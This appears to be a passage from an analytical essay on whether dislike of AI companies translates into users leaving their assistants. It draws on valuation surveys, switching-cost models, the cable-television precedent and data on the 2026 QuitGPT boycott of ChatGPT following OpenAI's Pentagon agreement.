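About a quarter of users would accept a dollar to give up every AI tool for a month. The typical user would do it for less than $20, the price of a basic monthly subscription. Nearly half of the mean, about $60, comes from the part of the curve between $200 and $500, where only a minority of users still refuse the offer. If every user had the median valuation, the annual total would be $16 billion.

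Most people in the minority use AI a lot. Regular users had a median about $37 higher than infrequent users after adjustment for other differences, and use at work added about $9.

A modest increase in dislike could therefore outweigh the typical user's private benefit. The $11.48 already reflects any guilt or embarrassment users feel now. If a scandal or a change in social norms made using AI feel $12 a month worse, about half of users would have reason to stop. The companies might lose little revenue, since most users pay nothing. The enthusiasts, who matter much more for revenue, would need a far stronger reason to leave.

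### How far to trust the answers

No one in these surveys had to give anything up or received any of the money offered. People often misjudge what they would do in hypothetical situations, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this concern. They reply that the bias probably affected both surveys, so the change between them is more informative than the level in either one. They add that anonymity may have made people less tempted to give a respectable answer.

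Earlier work on Facebook gives some further reason to trust the survey. *Accounting for free goods in GDP* (2025), an economics blog post, describes an experiment in which researchers carried out one in every 200 choices, checked whether the people selected stayed off Facebook for 30 days, and paid only those who did. Brynjolfsson (2025), in a set of conference slides titled *GDP-B*, reports that people valued Facebook more highly when the stakes were real than when they were hypothetical. If AI works the same way, the survey understates its value. But the result may not apply to AI, because Facebook connects people to their friends and stores their photographs, and an assistant may be easier or harder to give up than people expect.

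The same slides give a preliminary median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, from surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median of $0.52 for all AI tools together in a small survey in December 2024, and $3.39 the following July. Losing every AI tool, including ChatGPT, cannot be a smaller loss to someone than losing ChatGPT alone. The results evidently depend a great deal on the sample and question format, so the dollar figures are rough.

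The upper end of the curve is uncertain in both directions. The fitted curve implies that 18% of respondents would reject $500, but only 12% did, so it may exaggerate how many people place a very high value on AI. But the $500 cap hides how much more those 12% would demand. If they would all demand $1,000, the mean would rise by another $60.

Respondents came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, and may be more familiar with AI than most people. The researchers answer that they studied only users and took the number of users from a separate national survey. That corrects the number of users but not how much they value the tools. If users on Prolific use AI more than the average user does, $124.50 is too high for the country.

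*What AI is actually worth*, a blog post, argues that the $172 billion is five to ten times too high. It argues that people who valued ChatGPT at $124.50 a month would surely pay $20 for it, yet about 94% of weekly users do not. This argument is weaker than it looks because those users already have ChatGPT free, so the $20 buys only the difference between the free and paid versions. The post also lowers the figure because people could turn to Google or colleagues instead, but respondents who imagined a month without AI could already take those options into account.

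A better objection in the post is that people usually demand much more to give something up than they would pay to get it, about seven times as much on average across many goods. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that willingness to accept is the right measure of the benefit people get from something they already have. They may be right, but a company that needs to turn free users into customers depends on what those users would pay. Although high valuations from users are good evidence that people would miss AI tools, they are poor evidence that the tools can cover their costs.

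People can also be wrong about what is good for them. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,895 people who were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They were randomly assigned to abstain for either 14 days or one. The longer break made people less lonely and more sociable. Yet in a Pew survey, most chatbot users had said that chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships. The experiment left out anyone who wanted more than $40 a week, so it provides little evidence about the keenest users. For the rest, it suggests that the private benefit is smaller than they believe. But people's use depends on what they believe, so it would fall only if they noticed that the benefit was smaller.

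### One assistant, and everyone else's use

The offer covered all AI tools at once, so the answers don't measure loyalty to any one of them. For example, a user might value their favourite assistant at $100 a month but be able to get $97 of that value from a free rival. That user would want $100 to give up AI altogether, but only $3 to give up the favourite. Valuations did not differ significantly between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and respondents used 2.6 AI products on average. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which surveyed AI enthusiasts recruited mostly through technology forums, likewise found that 82% used two or more assistants.

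Users who are angry with OpenAI can keep nearly all the benefit they get from AI by switching to Gemini, so dislike of a single company is easier to act on than dislike of AI in general. Navigator Research found that 65% of people in competitive congressional districts viewed AI companies unfavourably and 23% favourably, but these figures measure opinion of the companies as a group.

Respondents also imagined that they alone went without AI for a month while colleagues, classmates and competitors kept using it. A copywriter might demand $300 because AI makes the work more pleasant, or because rivals who use it would take the clients. The data don't distinguish between these reasons, and only the first fits this explanation. The survey also didn't ask whether AI is good for society, so it can't show how much critics of AI value the tools compared with everyone else.

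### What would count against this view

Landymore interprets the Pew figures differently, saying that many people use AI at work because their bosses make them. The survey firm CloudResearch found that most of its uneasy participants used AI because it was practical and saved time, but some said it was in so many places that they could not really avoid it. Employers' demands cannot explain all AI use, since 51% of the users in the March 2026 survey did not use AI for their jobs.

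The most direct test of whether people value the tools is to remove the penalty for not using them. If an employer that requires AI makes it optional, and use drops sharply compared with similar firms that keep the requirement, then private benefit was not sustaining that use. A small drop would not be surprising, because any requirement applies to some people who gain nothing from following it. Schools could run the same comparison on coursework.

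Researchers could also ask people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, both alone and if everyone else gave it up too. People who simply find the tools useful should want a similar sum in both cases. If many people wanted $100 to give it up alone but would accept nothing, or even pay, to have everyone give it up, they would be using AI because others do.

Answers to Pew's questions on personal benefit could also count against this view, which predicts that people who stop finding chatbots helpful will stop using them, whatever they think of AI. If the share who say chatbots help their productivity fell over several years while daily use kept rising, something other than usefulness would have to be keeping people on them. If people who still found the tools helpful began to give them up because of AI's effects on others, the forecast of commercial failure would look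 much stronger than it does now.

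## The view that people use AI because they lack a real alternative

A person can dislike an AI assistant and still use it every day because giving it up would be worse. If many users are in that position, growing use is poor evidence of what people want. Krugman's complaint about force-fed AI and Landymore's point about bosses who require it are similar arguments. If they are right, AI products could be widely disliked for years without losing many customers, then lose a great many once an alternative appeared.

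### Three meanings of "no alternative"

People who say that users have no alternative may mean that every other assistant is clearly worse for the user's purposes. They may mean that good rivals exist but that defaults, bundles and the difficulty of switching keep people from using them. Or they may mean that it has become hard to do without AI at all, for example because a worker's colleagues all use it and managers now expect everyone to work at that speed. That worker might feel unable to stop using AI even with five assistants to choose from.

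| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| No good rival exists | People who try several assistants on their own tasks, without seeing the brands, keep choosing the same one | More competitors, or better ones |
| Barriers keep people from good rivals | Many people move when researchers change the default or transfer their data for them | Choice screens, data transfer, limits on bundling |
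| Doing without AI has become costly | People stop using AI when their colleagues or classmates stop too | Rules for a whole workplace, school or profession |

A remedy for one of these problems may not solve another. A choice screen, which makes users pick a product from a list instead of giving them a default, would not help a student who wants to write essays without AI but expects lower marks than classmates who use it. Making AI optional at work would not help someone who wants an assistant but dislikes the one on their office laptop.

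It may be fairly common for people to use Microsoft's Copilot because an employer or school provides it. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Among those on paid plans, 28% of Copilot users paid for the plan themselves, compared with 79% of ChatGPT users. An employer or school supplied the rest.

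### Exit and voice

In his classic *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty to the firm delays exit and gives complaints more time to work. Customers with no alternative can only complain, so a company can face a backlash and still keep nearly all of them.

Hirschman also saw that customers can keep switching between companies without changing what the companies do. Suppose two AI companies both train their models on users' conversations, and every month 1,000 angry customers leave each company for the other. Neither company loses customers overall, so neither has much reason to change. Dislike of an industry-wide practice could therefore cause a lot of switching but no commercial failure.

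In a 1992 study of Swedish industries, the marketing scholar Claes Fornell found that satisfaction matters less for loyalty where customers cannot easily leave. An unhappy customer of the only telephone company in town keeps paying because, unlike a supermarket customer, they cannot switch to a competitor. If the same holds for AI, opinion polls about a company should predict its sales well only where its users can easily leave.

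### How switching costs work

Hirschman generally treated exit as costless, but later economists worked out what happens when it isn't. Farrell and Klemperer (2006), in *Coordination and Lock-In*, trace switching costs to investments specific to one seller that a customer would have to repeat for another. The investment may be equipment or the time it takes to learn a product. It can also be psychological, because people come to prefer what they have already chosen or been given. Someone who has learned two products can switch between them without learning either again, but a customer who rents equipment has to return it with every switch. For AI assistants, Zou lists conversation history, saved preferences and uploaded files as sources of switching costs, since all of them build up with one provider.

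The simplest model in Farrell and Klemperer has two identical companies competing for one customer over two periods. Suppose serving the customer costs $40 a year, switching companies costs the customer $30, and neither company can commit in advance to its second-year price. In the second year, the rival cannot profitably charge less than $40, and switching would cost the customer another $30, so the customer's current company can charge just under $70. Both companies foresee this profit, so competition for the customer drives the first-year price down to $10. The customer pays about $80 over the two years, which is what the service costs to supply.

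The customer probably enjoys the first year and resents the second, but stays through both. A company with locked-in customers earns the most by raising its price almost to the point where they would leave, so low satisfaction and high retention can easily go together. Adding advertisements to a free assistant looks like the start of this pattern, although a company may also do so simply because it is losing money.

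The need to attract new customers limits such pricing when a company must charge everyone the same price, because a price that earns more from existing customers may deter new ones. AI companies still have many people to win over. Farrell and Klemperer nevertheless judge that switching costs are more likely to raise prices than lower them, and they favour policies that make rival products compatible. For AI assistants, compatibility might mean letting users take their saved preferences and past conversations to a competitor.

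Barriers can also make rivals worse over time. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2023) models search engines that improve as more people use them. If a default brings the leading engine more searches, the engine improves, giving the next user more reason to stay. Defaults can therefore have large effects even if each user can switch easily. In the same model, a default that favours a smaller engine for a limited group of users can help it catch up, so Hovenkamp doubts mandatory choice screens that abolish defaults altogether. The argument applies to AI assistants only to the extent that they also improve as more people use them.

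### What happened to cable television

American cable television shows how long customers can go on paying companies they dislike. Most cable companies were local monopolies until satellite television became a serious rival in the mid-1990s, so unhappy customers' main recourse was to complain. According to Chicago Booth's *Consumers and Their Satellite Dishes*, public outcry over rising prices led the government to regulate cable again in 1992. Four years later it deregulated cable, hoping that competition would hold prices down instead.

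Cable customers could switch to satellite television, but switching was expensive. In *Measuring consumer switching costs in the television industry*, Shcherbakov (2016) used data from 1992 to 2006 to estimate switching costs of $159 to $242 for cable and $212 to $276 for satellite, in 1997 dollars. If switching costs $200, a customer who moves to a service worth $10 a month more needs 20 months to recover the cost. In *Competition between Cable Television and Direct Broadcast Satellite*, a staff paper from the American communications regulator, Wise and Duwadi (2005) also warned that cable subscribers might face substantial costs in moving to satellite.

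The American Customer Satisfaction Index (ACSI), which Fornell founded, surveys customers and scores industries from 0 to 100. In 2015, subscription television scored 63, tied with internet service for the lowest score among 43 industries, Cablefax reported. Fornell warned then that people had more alternatives than ever and that low satisfaction could lead more of them to cancel. By 2018 the score was 62, the lowest in 11 years according to Fortune (2018). This implies that customers had been about as unhappy in 2007, when few of them could have replaced cable with streaming.

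Customers had begun to leave well before 2018. Prince and Greenstein (2013), in *Measuring Consumer Preferences for Video Content Provision via Cord-Cutting Behavior*, found that many households dropped cable or satellite as streaming emerged. A recession and the switch to digital broadcasting happened in the same years, so streaming may not explain all of those departures. Customers kept leaving, and ACSI's *Subscription TV Hits Record High While Video Streaming and Sports Betting Slip* (2026) describes subscription television as the industry that consumers "spent a decade abandoning".

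That release also gives subscription television a score of 72, its highest ever. Service may well have improved, since customers rated every aspect of it higher than a year earlier. But the score would probably have risen anyway as the unhappiest customers left. Imagine 100 subscribers, half of whom score their service at 80 and half at 44, for an average of 62. If 35 of the unhappy half cancel, the average among the remaining 65 is about 72, although nobody likes the service any more than before. A similar rise in satisfaction among the users of an AI assistant could accompany either success or decline, so it would need checking against the number of users. (Video streaming still scored higher than subscription television, at 77 in the full ACSI (2026) study.)

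Many cable television companies also sold internet service, which customers liked no better. Streaming gave households a reason to cancel cable, but they needed an internet connection to watch it, so internet providers could be just as unpopular without losing as many customers. Internet providers' satisfaction score has since risen to 73, with fibre services at 76 and others at 71 (ACSI, 2026). The figures do not show how much of that rise came from better service and how much from new competition.

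Cable's history suggests that dislike can become commercially important when a substitute arrives, though no one in 1992 could have used that history to predict when one would. Users who dislike one AI company can already switch to another, but no substitute has yet drawn customers away from AI assistants as a whole, as streaming did from cable.

### A user's choice in numbers

A small model shows why the object of someone's dislike matters as much as its strength. A user can keep their present assistant, switch to a rival or do without AI. Let *p*, *r* and *n* be the monthly value of each option, before any dislike. Let *f* be the monthly cost to the user of disliking the company behind the present assistant, and *a* the monthly cost of disliking AI as such. Switching costs *S* once, and the user looks *T* months ahead. The options are then worth:

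- Stay: *T*(*p* − *f* − *a*)
- Switch: *T*(*r* − *a*) − *S*
- Use no AI: *T* × *n*

The model assumes that the user has no particular objection to the rival's maker and that giving up AI has no one-off cost. Switching beats staying when

*T*(*r* − *p* + *f*) > *S*

Dislike of AI in general is not part of this condition, because the user would feel it toward the rival too. Suppose a user has neither kind of dislike, the rival is worth $3 a month more to them, and switching costs $30. Switching then breaks even after ten months. A user who looks six months ahead expects to gain $18 from the rival and stays, while one who looks 12 months ahead expects to gain $36 and switches.

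Now suppose that the present assistant is worth $20 a month, the rival $23 and doing without AI $8, because the user could still search the web or ask a colleague. For the user who looks six months ahead, the totals are:

| Dislike | Stay | Switch | Use no AI | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $120 | $108 | $48 | Stay |
| $4 a month, of the company | $96 | $108 | $48 | Switch |
| $4 a month, of AI as such | $96 | $84 | $48 | Stay |
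| $13 a month, of AI as such | $42 | $30 | $48 | Use no AI |

This user switches to the rival if their dislike of the company outweighs $2 a month in value. They give up AI assistants altogether only if their dislike of AI itself outweighs $12 a month, the assistant's full value compared with having none. That figure is close to the $11.48 a month that Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated for the typical American user. Milder dislike could still matter commercially, because people can stop using AI for the tasks where it helps them least. It could also make them unwilling to pay for a subscription.

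Each meaning of "no alternative" changes a different part of the model. If no good rival exists, or the user has never thought of one, dislike of the company must exceed $12 a month, rather than $2, before the user leaves, because leaving the company means giving up AI. Barriers to switching raise the switching cost, *S*. If *S* is $60, dislike of the company must exceed $7 a month before this user switches. Pressure from employers or classmates lowers *n*, the value of doing without AI. If lost work or lower marks reduce *n* from $8 a month to −$5, dislike of AI must exceed $25 a month before the user stops.

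Survey answers can replace some of these invented figures. Zou asked people to choose between hypothetical plans that differed in price and in how the company handled their data. Their choices implied that they would pay $11.20 a month to keep human reviewers out of their conversations, $6.46 to avoid sponsored answers and $2.97 to keep their conversations out of training. If one assistant adds advertisements and an equally good rival has none, avoiding them for six months is worth $38.76 to a user, which is more than a $30 switching cost. By these figures, OpenAI's advertisements should have driven many of the users who saw them to competitors.

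ChatGPT still kept growing. Some users may have left but been outnumbered by new ones, and people may object to advertisements less in practice than in a hypothetical choice. Switching may also cost more than $30, or users may not have seriously considered the rivals.

### Free rivals and the rivals people consider

The last of those possibilities matters because ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and Meta AI all have free versions, and anyone with a browser can compare two of them in a few minutes. A cable subscriber in 1990 had nothing comparable. If people stay with an assistant when leaving is this easy, the obvious explanation is that they like it well enough, even if they tell pollsters they dislike AI. This is a serious problem for the claim that no good rival exists, and it weakens the claim about barriers. It doesn't affect the claim about the difficulty of doing without AI, because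 a choice of free assistants doesn't help someone who wants to avoid AI altogether.

Defenders of the claim about barriers can reply that a product may be available without anyone considering it. People usually choose from a short list of products that come to mind, and a free rival that is not on the list puts little pressure on the company they use now. Zou's survey measured how many users reach each stage:

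| Assistant | Have heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 79% | 35% | 4% |
| Meta AI | 77% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Grok | 69% | 20% | 2% |

More than half of those who had heard of Claude had not used it in the past month. Among people who knew of Claude but did not use it, 41% ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 76% of its users. This 35-point gap was larger than ChatGPT's, which was 24 points. Using Claude may make people trust it, in which case many people are passing over an assistant they would like. Or people who already trust Claude may be more likely to try it. Zou acknowledges that a single survey is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Some of the non-users may also have tried Claude earlier and decided against it.

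The figures for Gemini support the reply less well. In the past month, 86% of these users had used ChatGPT and 77% had used Gemini, so at least 63% had used both of the two largest assistants. Yet ChatGPT was the main tool of more than twice as many people as Gemini. Lack of awareness cannot explain that difference, but preference, habit or a store of old conversations could.

People also can't leave a company over a practice they don't know about. More than 80% of users were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but roughly 60% did not know whether their own assistant's maker trained its models on those conversations. Someone who would leave over this kind of training may be staying only because they have never checked whether it happens.

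A study of television viewers offers a way to tell whether people stay with a product because they don't look at its rivals or because switching is difficult. According to Farrell and Klemperer, Moshkin and Shachar reasoned that viewers who don't look around will leave a channel only when it suits them badly, while viewers who know the other channels but find switching difficult will also respond to what those channels offer. They estimated that 28% of viewers behaved in the first way and 72% in the second. Researchers could run the same test on AI assistants by following users as the products change. If ChatGPT users left when ChatGPT got worse but ignored improvements in Claude, a free trial or an advertisement would probably win Claude more users than a tool for transferring old conversations.

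## Whether users leave when a rival is easy to reach

In late February 2026, OpenAI made a deal that gave many ChatGPT users a reason to leave, even if the product worked well for them. They could easily switch to a free rival whose maker had just turned down a similar deal. The boycott that followed is the best test so far of whether people stop using an assistant because they dislike its maker.

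### The Pentagon agreement

The dispute began over Anthropic's contract with the US Department of War (the Pentagon). *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the department demanded the right to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", potentially including surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. On Friday, February 27, the company lost the contract, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology within six months. Hours later, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would supply models for the Pentagon's classified network. Altman said the agreement ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, as Anthropic had wanted. Critics called the deal opportunistic because Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's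 stand.

A campaign called QuitGPT had been running since January, and the agreement brought it a much larger audience. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga*, some people also objected that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given $25 million to a political group that supports Trump. Users posted guides to deleting a ChatGPT account and moving to Claude, which had recently added a way to import the information another assistant had saved about a user. In terms of the switching-cost model, dislike of the company rose as switching costs fell.

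### What a 295% rise in uninstalls means

The most widely quoted figure comes from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app use. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reported that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. Uninstalls almost quadrupled, but the number of people who left depends on how many normally delete the app. If one user in 2,000 does so on a typical day, only about four in 2,000 did so that Saturday.

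Uninstalls stayed high from February 28 to March 3, averaging three times the level of the previous 30 days. At the same hypothetical starting rate, 12 users in 2,000 would have deleted the app over those four days instead of the usual 4, an extra loss of 0.4% of users.

Several news outlets also reported that ChatGPT's normal daily uninstall rate was 9%. This must be the average change in the number of uninstalls from one day to the next, because if 9% of users deleted the app every day, 94% of them would be gone within a month.

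ChatGPT's American downloads rose 14% on Friday, then fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, which left them only about 6% below Thursday's level. Claude's rose 37% on Friday and 51% on Saturday, doubling in two days. On March 2, more Americans downloaded Claude than ChatGPT for the first time in Sensor Tower's records.

Daily use changed less. The number of Americans using the ChatGPT app fell 13% on Saturday and 5% on Sunday, but according to Lee it was only 2% lower than the previous week, so most of the drop was probably the usual weekend lull. Claude's American daily users rose by about 27% over the three days. But ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times as large as Claude's. If the ratio was similar in the United States, ChatGPT would have lost less than half a percent of its daily users even if all of Claude's new ones had left ChatGPT.

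### How many people took part

The campaign's own count grew quickly, from an early figure of 700,000 (Tom's Guide, *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT*) to 1.5 million by March 3 (Tech Newsday, *QuitGPT*, 2026) and 2.5 million soon afterwards (Alberto, *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*). According to Tech Newsday, the count included people who had cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message or registered on the campaign's website. Many of those counted may never have stopped using ChatGPT, and other users surely left without telling the campaign.

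Taken at face value, the figure of 2.5 million people was 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If they were all American, they were about 2% of the roughly 115 million Americans who use AI tools. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $150 million a quarter, or 1.5% of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Since most ChatGPT users pay nothing, the real loss was probably far smaller.

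Alberto asks whether a minority of this size could still lead many more users to leave, and cites a 2018 experiment by Damon Centola and colleagues. In groups of 20 people who had settled on a shared convention, a committed minority overturned the convention once it made up 25% of the group, and smaller minorities failed. A quarter of ChatGPT's users would have been 225 million people. Alberto concedes that the experiment was about social norms. People in it gained by doing what the others did, whereas someone who moves to Claude loses little if their friends stay with ChatGPT. Each departure therefore does little to cause the next, and a boycott of an assistant has no obvious tipping point.

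The campaign may have had more effect as a complaint than through lost users. Within days, Altman wrote that OpenAI "shouldn't have rushed" the announcement and promised to amend the contract to exclude domestic surveillance of US citizens, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. OpenAI still had almost all of its users at that point.

### ChatGPT after the boycott

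ChatGPT kept gaining users after the boycott, but more slowly at first. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz calculated that ChatGPT gained 500 million weekly users in the year before the boycott, or about 42 million a month. Over the next five months it gained about 20 million a month. Then it added 200 million in two months, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026), a Chinese news item on an interview with an OpenAI manager.

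The boycott coincided with the slowdown but was too small to explain it. At the earlier pace, ChatGPT would have gained about 110 million more users by July than it did, over 40 times the number the campaign claimed. OpenAI was also behind schedule before the boycott began. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026) reports that the company had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

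Revenue and paid subscriptions also kept growing, fast enough to hide a few hundred thousand cancellations in March.

ChatGPT's share of the market is the one measure that clearly worsened. These are estimates by Similarweb, a web analytics firm, of how worldwide visits to AI websites divide between assistants, as reported by PPC Land:

| | June 2025 | January 2026 | March 2026 | Late May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
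| ChatGPT | 76.4% | 64.6% | 56.7% | 52.7% |
| Gemini | 8.9% | 22% | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| Claude | 1.6% | 2.0% | 6.0% | 8.9% |

ChatGPT's market share fell by about 12 points in the seven months before January and by another 12 in the four months after it. Gemini took nearly all of the earlier loss. The Decoder's *ChatGPT bleeds market share as Claude posts explosive monthly growth* attributes Gemini's rise to Google promoting it on Android phones. After January, Claude gained more than Gemini did, so something changed in Claude's favour early in 2026. ChatGPT's decline was well under way by then, and Nolan (2026) described it in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* three weeks before the Pentagon agreement.

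A company can lose market share without losing users if its rivals grow faster. ChatGPT's website had about 5.4 billion visits in both February and June and about 6 billion in October, its highest monthly total in a year, according to IT之家's *Claude 10月网站访问量12.53亿次创历史新高，超过OpenAI ChatGPT和谷歌Gemini* (2026).

Estimates of share also differ widely. In June, *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) reported that ChatGPT no longer had half the market. Graphite, a marketing firm, estimated its share at 80.4% for the same month and 81.2% for September. Graphite counts sessions on websites and in apps across six chatbots, and EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) puts the September total at 76 billion. Counting sessions favours ChatGPT because its users open it often. Someone who uses ChatGPT 20 times a week and Gemini once counts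 as one user of each, but ChatGPT gets 95% of that person's sessions. Much of ChatGPT's apparent loss may therefore come from people who are trying a second assistant but still use ChatGPT.

### Whether Claude kept its new users

Claude's gains lasted. Its website had 203 million visits in January and 824 million in April, and from May to August it stayed between 947 million and 969 million a month, according to Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*. In October it jumped again, to 1.25 billion. Visits should have dropped by summer if most of the people who arrived in March had soon lost interest and others hadn't replaced them. However, TechRadar reports that Claude's share of the visits that chatbots send to other websites more than doubled in March, to 2.91%, then slipped to 2.66% in April.

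Rijo also gives a direct measure of loyalty. The share of new visitors to Claude's website who were still using it six months later rose from 25% to 45%. But the data end in August, so the 45% figure probably describes people who arrived by February, before or just as the boycott began. To find out whether boycotters stayed, Anthropic would have to compare people who joined that weekend with people who joined a few weeks earlier.

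Claude gained paying customers too. According to Andreessen Horowitz, ChatGPT had eight times as many paying American subscribers as Claude in January. The firm's October report, *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), puts the ratio at three to one. Unless ChatGPT lost paying American subscribers, Claude's must have grown to more than two and a half times their January number.

Receipts show what happened to people who were already paying for both. YipitData, a firm that analyses customers' emailed receipts, followed Americans who had a ChatGPT subscription at the end of December 2025. YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* gives these results for the end of June:

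| Paying for in December | People | Still paying for ChatGPT in June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT only | 40,857 | 80.4% |
| ChatGPT and Claude | 2,439 | 72.5% |

Subscribers who also had Claude were more likely to leave ChatGPT. Of these, 24.7% kept only Claude and 5% kept only ChatGPT. But few people had both subscriptions, so even if Claude caused the whole eight-point difference, ChatGPT lost fewer than 200 of these 43,296 subscribers to it. The figures exclude anyone who took up Claude after December, and they don't show why people cancelled.

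### Other reasons for Claude's rise

Claude was gaining before the boycott. During the Super Bowl in early February, Anthropic ran ads mocking OpenAI's decision to put ads in ChatGPT. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Claude ranked 42nd in Apple's App Store before these ads, then rose into the top ten and stayed there. Lee instead reports that it climbed more than 20 places in the final week of February, which would suggest that the Pentagon dispute caused more of the rise. Similarweb estimated that Claude's American downloads that week were about 20 times their January level, but warned that the dispute might not be the only cause.

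Claude had also improved. Apptopia (2026), another app analytics firm, found that the most active tenth of Claude's users spent 39 minutes a day on it in June 2025 and 186 minutes in December. The share of all users who left within 30 days fell from 55% to 46%. *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over $1B* (Brookhart, Huang and Patel, 2026) credits Anthropic's commercial success to Claude Code, its programming tool. Price is a less likely explanation, because ChatGPT and Claude both had free versions throughout.

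Only 0.46% of Claude's web traffic was paid, meaning it came from online ads. The Super Bowl ads may still have brought visitors, because someone who sees a television commercial and types in Claude's address counts as unpaid traffic. According to Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity*, Anthropic was increasing its spending on search ads faster than its two main rivals, though from a much lower level.

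The order of events helps separate dislike of OpenAI from interest in Anthropic. Claude's downloads had already jumped on the Friday, when the main news was Anthropic's refusal and Trump's attack on it. Gemini's American downloads rose only 9% over the same two days. If people had only wanted to leave OpenAI, Gemini should have gained more, since it was better known than Claude. Many of Claude's new users were probably drawn by admiration for Anthropic or curiosity about a company the president had denounced, and some may have kept using ChatGPT as well.

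### Two boycotts of groceries

The historian Rutger Bregman, an early promoter of QuitGPT, expected it to work because it had a clear target and people had good alternatives. Alberto quotes him comparing QuitGPT with the 2023 boycott of Bud Light, an American beer, which began when conservative customers objected to a promotion with a transgender influencer. In *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later* (2024), the marketing researchers Jūra Liaukonytė, Anna Tuchman and Xinrong Zhu used household purchase data to show that Bud Light's sales in the three months after the controversy were more than a quarter below their level in the same months of earlier years.

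The same researchers had found a quite different result at Goya, which makes beans and other staples of Latin American cooking. In July 2020 its chief executive praised Trump, and calls for a boycott spread on social media. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (2023) reports that Goya's sales rose by 22% because Trump's supporters bought its products in sympathy, then returned to normal within three weeks. The researchers detected no boycott among Latino households, Goya's main customers, who may have had no other brand they liked as much.

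Close substitutes help explain why the beer and bean boycotts had different results. Another light beer is on the same shelf at a similar price, and drinkers have nothing to transfer or relearn. ChatGPT also has rivals that are easy to switch to, but it lost a far smaller share of its customers than Bud Light did. Bud Light offended a large part of its market, while most ChatGPT users live outside the United States and may never have heard of the Pentagon contract. Beer drinkers also choose again every time they shop, whereas free ChatGPT users never make a purchase and subscribers keep paying until they cancel. A good alternative makes a boycott easy to join, but many customers still have to care about the grievance and have an occasion to act on it.

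### What users said in June

Zou's survey took place about three months after the boycott, when ChatGPT was still the main tool of 58% of users. Zou works for Profound, a company that sells services for tracking how brands appear in AI assistants' answers, and recruited respondents through Prolific. Zou weighted the answers to match the age and education of American AI users, but that can't correct for an unusual interest in trying new tools. Dividing Pew's February figures by the 49% of adults who use chatbots gives a rough comparison:

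| Assistant | Pew: chatbot users who use it, February | Zou: used it in the past month, June |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini | 49% | 77% |
| Copilot | 35% | 35% |
| Meta AI | 29% | 21% |
| Grok | 16% | 20% |
| Claude | 12% | 34% |

Claude's much higher figure in June could partly reflect its growth in the spring. But the boycott can't explain the equally large gap for Gemini, so Zou's respondents probably use more assistants than most Americans do. The differences between the two surveys are therefore not good evidence of a trend.

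Even in this group, multihoming was often limited. Four in five users had tried a second assistant, but only 43% used different assistants as their main tool for different kinds of task. Zou asked about six kinds, including coding, finding information and personal advice. Only 7% of users relied on Claude overall, but it was the main tool for 33% of coders, close to ChatGPT's 39%. An angry programmer could therefore move their coding, the work they were most likely to pay for, to Claude and still use ChatGPT for other tasks. 34% of Claude's users and 32% of ChatGPT's are on a paid plan.

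Trust did not follow popularity. Among the 592 people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude above ChatGPT. But 54% of those who knew ChatGPT and did not use it put it among their three most trusted assistants, and the equivalent figure for Claude was 41%. Any damage the boycott did to ChatGPT's reputation still left it more trusted by non-users than Claude, which had gained from the dispute. Without a survey from before February, nobody can tell how much either figure had changed. Between 35% and 37% of each major assistant's users trusted AI as a whole, so that trust probably had little to do with which assistant they chose.

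Most users have concerns about privacy, but few act on them. Only 18% had ever paid for a plan with better protection. Zou counted how many of five precautions each person had taken, such as deleting their history or using temporary chats. Users who knew whether their assistant's maker trains on conversations had taken 0.34 more precautions than similar users who did not know. Each extra point of concern on a five-point scale was associated with only 0.17 more precautions. Zou concludes that lack of knowledge keeps people from taking precautions more than lack of concern does, though careful people may also be more likely to look up the policy.

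The Pentagon agreement was front-page news, so ignorance was less of an obstacle to leaving than it is with data policies, at least in the United States. Most users stayed even though they knew what OpenAI had done, which company had refused, and how to move their chats.

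## How much use a default creates

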